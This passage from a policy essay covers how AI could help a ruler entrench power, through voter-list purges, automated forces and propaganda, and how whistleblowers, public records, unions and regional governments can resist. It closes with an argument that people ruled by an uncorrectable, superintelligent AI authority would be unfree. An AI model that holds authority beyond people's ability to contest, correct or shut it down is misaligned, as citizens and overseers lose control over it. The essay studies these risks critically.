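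| Automated police and soldiers | Protect a ruler who has lost and refuses to leave | No |

Wrongly removing people from voter lists is the threat that needs the least new technology. Several American states used a program called Crosscheck, which compared names and birth dates to find people registered in two states. Sharad Goel and colleagues estimated in 2020 that one of its proposed methods for removing names would have deleted about 300 registrations used to cast apparently legitimate votes for each one used to vote twice. Crosscheck used simple matching rather than modern AI, and officials did not have to follow it. But small errors can decide an election. Joe Biden won Georgia in 2020 by 11,779 votes. If software had kept one in every 200 of his voters there from voting, and none of Trump's, he would have lost the state.

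Automated forces are a more distant threat but the most serious one, since voting achieves nothing if a defeated ruler can stay in power. Human soldiers who fear prosecution have more reason to desert a ruler as they become more certain that he will lose power, but a ruler who commanded AI forces could stay even after every human supporter had abandoned him.

Propaganda receives the most public attention of the four, and fear of it can also be dangerous. In December 2024 Romania's Constitutional Court cancelled the first round of a presidential election after intelligence reports of a covert online campaign for the leading candidate. Romanians voted again the following May, but a ruler who controlled the courts could use the same argument to cancel any election he was losing. The law should therefore require a new vote within a fixed time and, if the incumbent's term ends before then, put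 someone else in charge until the vote.

A persuasive ruler might also get voters to agree to end elections. Popper thought that no majority, however large, should be able to give up the right to dismiss a government. Many constitutions allow a large enough majority to do so. Germany's Basic Law forbids any amendment that would abolish democracy, but even that article has no force unless people defend it.

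### Helping citizens and officials resist

People who want to restrain a ruler have to learn of a violation, know that others have learned of it, and act without becoming easy targets. Whistleblowers help people learn of violations. In the United States, federal employees who report wrongdoing can ask the Office of Special Counsel for protection, but President Trump fired its head, Hampton Dellinger, in February 2025. A government programmer who discovers that the benefit software targets opposition districts needs a way to tell Congress directly and protection that a court can enforce. As governments employ fewer people, each remaining witness becomes more important and easier to identify, and a promise of anonymity does little to protect someone if only four engineers could have seen an instruction.

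Safeguards based on public records depend less on one person's courage. If the law requires a ministry to publish its software's instructions, everyone can see them and knows that everyone else can. An opposition party, a newspaper and a group of claimants can then object to the same sentence on the same day. The ministry could still use secret instructions, so auditors need to compare what it publishes with what its software runs.

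Private communication has the most direct experimental support, since private messages substantially reduced attacks in Cason and Mui's game. Enikolopov and colleagues found in 2020 that Russian cities where more people used the social network VK were more likely to have protests in 2011. VK seems to have helped people organise rather than turned them against the government. Russian police later used VK posts to prosecute critics. Encrypted messages are safer for citizens, but criminals use them too. A democracy can still let the police search a suspect's phone with a judge's order. Scanning everyone's messages would give the next bad ruler a list of resisters.

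AI tools could help citizens discover that they share a complaint. A legal aid group could use its chatbot to find that 300 people had brought in nearly identical letters about back pay, and with their permission put them in touch with one another. That would solve a problem that defeated many victims of Robodebt, who couldn't find each other. But if the group rents its model from a company that depends on government contracts, the minister may be able to pressure the company. People can also use AI to fake a million complaints as easily as a ministry can fake support, and then nobody knows how many real people object. Meetings, strikes and street protests will therefore probably keep their value as evidence of opposition.

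Civil society groups are most useful when they connect ordinary citizens with people who have some power. Solidarity, the Polish trade union, had about 10 million members in 1981, including many members of the ruling Communist Party. The government banned it under martial law, but it survived underground. In 1989 it negotiated partly free elections and won them, and the Communists gave up power without bloodshed. Its strikes mattered because the state needed shipyards and mines to keep working. If machines did that work, a union could still organise and inform people, but it would lose its strongest threat, the strike.

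Regional governments with their own money, staff and legal powers can resist a bad national ruler. *The Economic Role of Political Institutions* (Weingast 1995) argues that federalism limited the state's ability to confiscate wealth in both England and the United States. In January 2021 President Trump asked Georgia's secretary of state, Brad Raffensperger, a fellow Republican, to "find 11,780 votes", one more than Biden's margin. Raffensperger refused, and Trump had no power to fire him. Regional governments can also be bad rulers, as Southern states were when they resisted desegregation. Regional governments should therefore keep control of elections and their own police, while national courts keep the power to protect people's rights against them. Regional control of elections will be a weaker safeguard if the national government controls the software that every region uses to run them.

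Public records and regional control of elections seem the most urgent of these responses, because both are much easier to establish before a bad ruler takes office. None of the responses helps much if citizens who are safe will not defend those in danger. *Microfoundations of the Rule of Law* (Hadfield and Weingast, 2014) argues that ordinary people sustain a legal order by acting together to punish violations, and cites two decades of largely failed attempts to build the rule of law in poor and post-communist countries.

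### If an AI system held the authority

Some writers worry about a government in which AI itself makes binding decisions. Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, argues that theories of government assume that rulers and citizens have roughly similar minds. Citizens can judge a minister's reasons because they could have thought of them too. Rost considers a superintelligent AI with authority over a limited set of problems. He tests this arrangement on six points, including legitimacy, accountability and whether people could correct the system or shut it down, and finds basic failures on four. Better institutions might fix two of these by limiting the AI's authority and making the arrangement more resilient.

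The other two failures are harder. Citizens could not follow the AI's reasons and could never become its equals, so they would have no effective way to contest what it did. Rost borrows the philosopher Philip Pettit's standard that people are unfree if someone has unchecked power to interfere in their lives, even if that power is never used. By this standard, people ruled by a kind and brilliant AI would be unfree, as they are under a kind dictator.

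Most of this does not apply to a human ruler who uses AI. A president's mind is like other people's, so he can't truthfully say that his motives are beyond human understanding. Voters can dismiss him, journalists can question him and a court can imprison him. The difference narrows if he approves whatever his AI recommends, because then he can't explain the decision either, and dismissing him changes little if his successor approves the same system's advice.

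One part of Rost's argument does apply to human rulers. He thinks checks that normally work independently would start to fail together, because they all rely on people understanding what the authority is doing. The same could happen if a ruler's software makes millions of decisions that legislators, judges and auditors can't follow. Having several separate institutions would then add much less protection. But a legislature can still require the ruler to use systems that outsiders can test, and refuse to fund those they can't.
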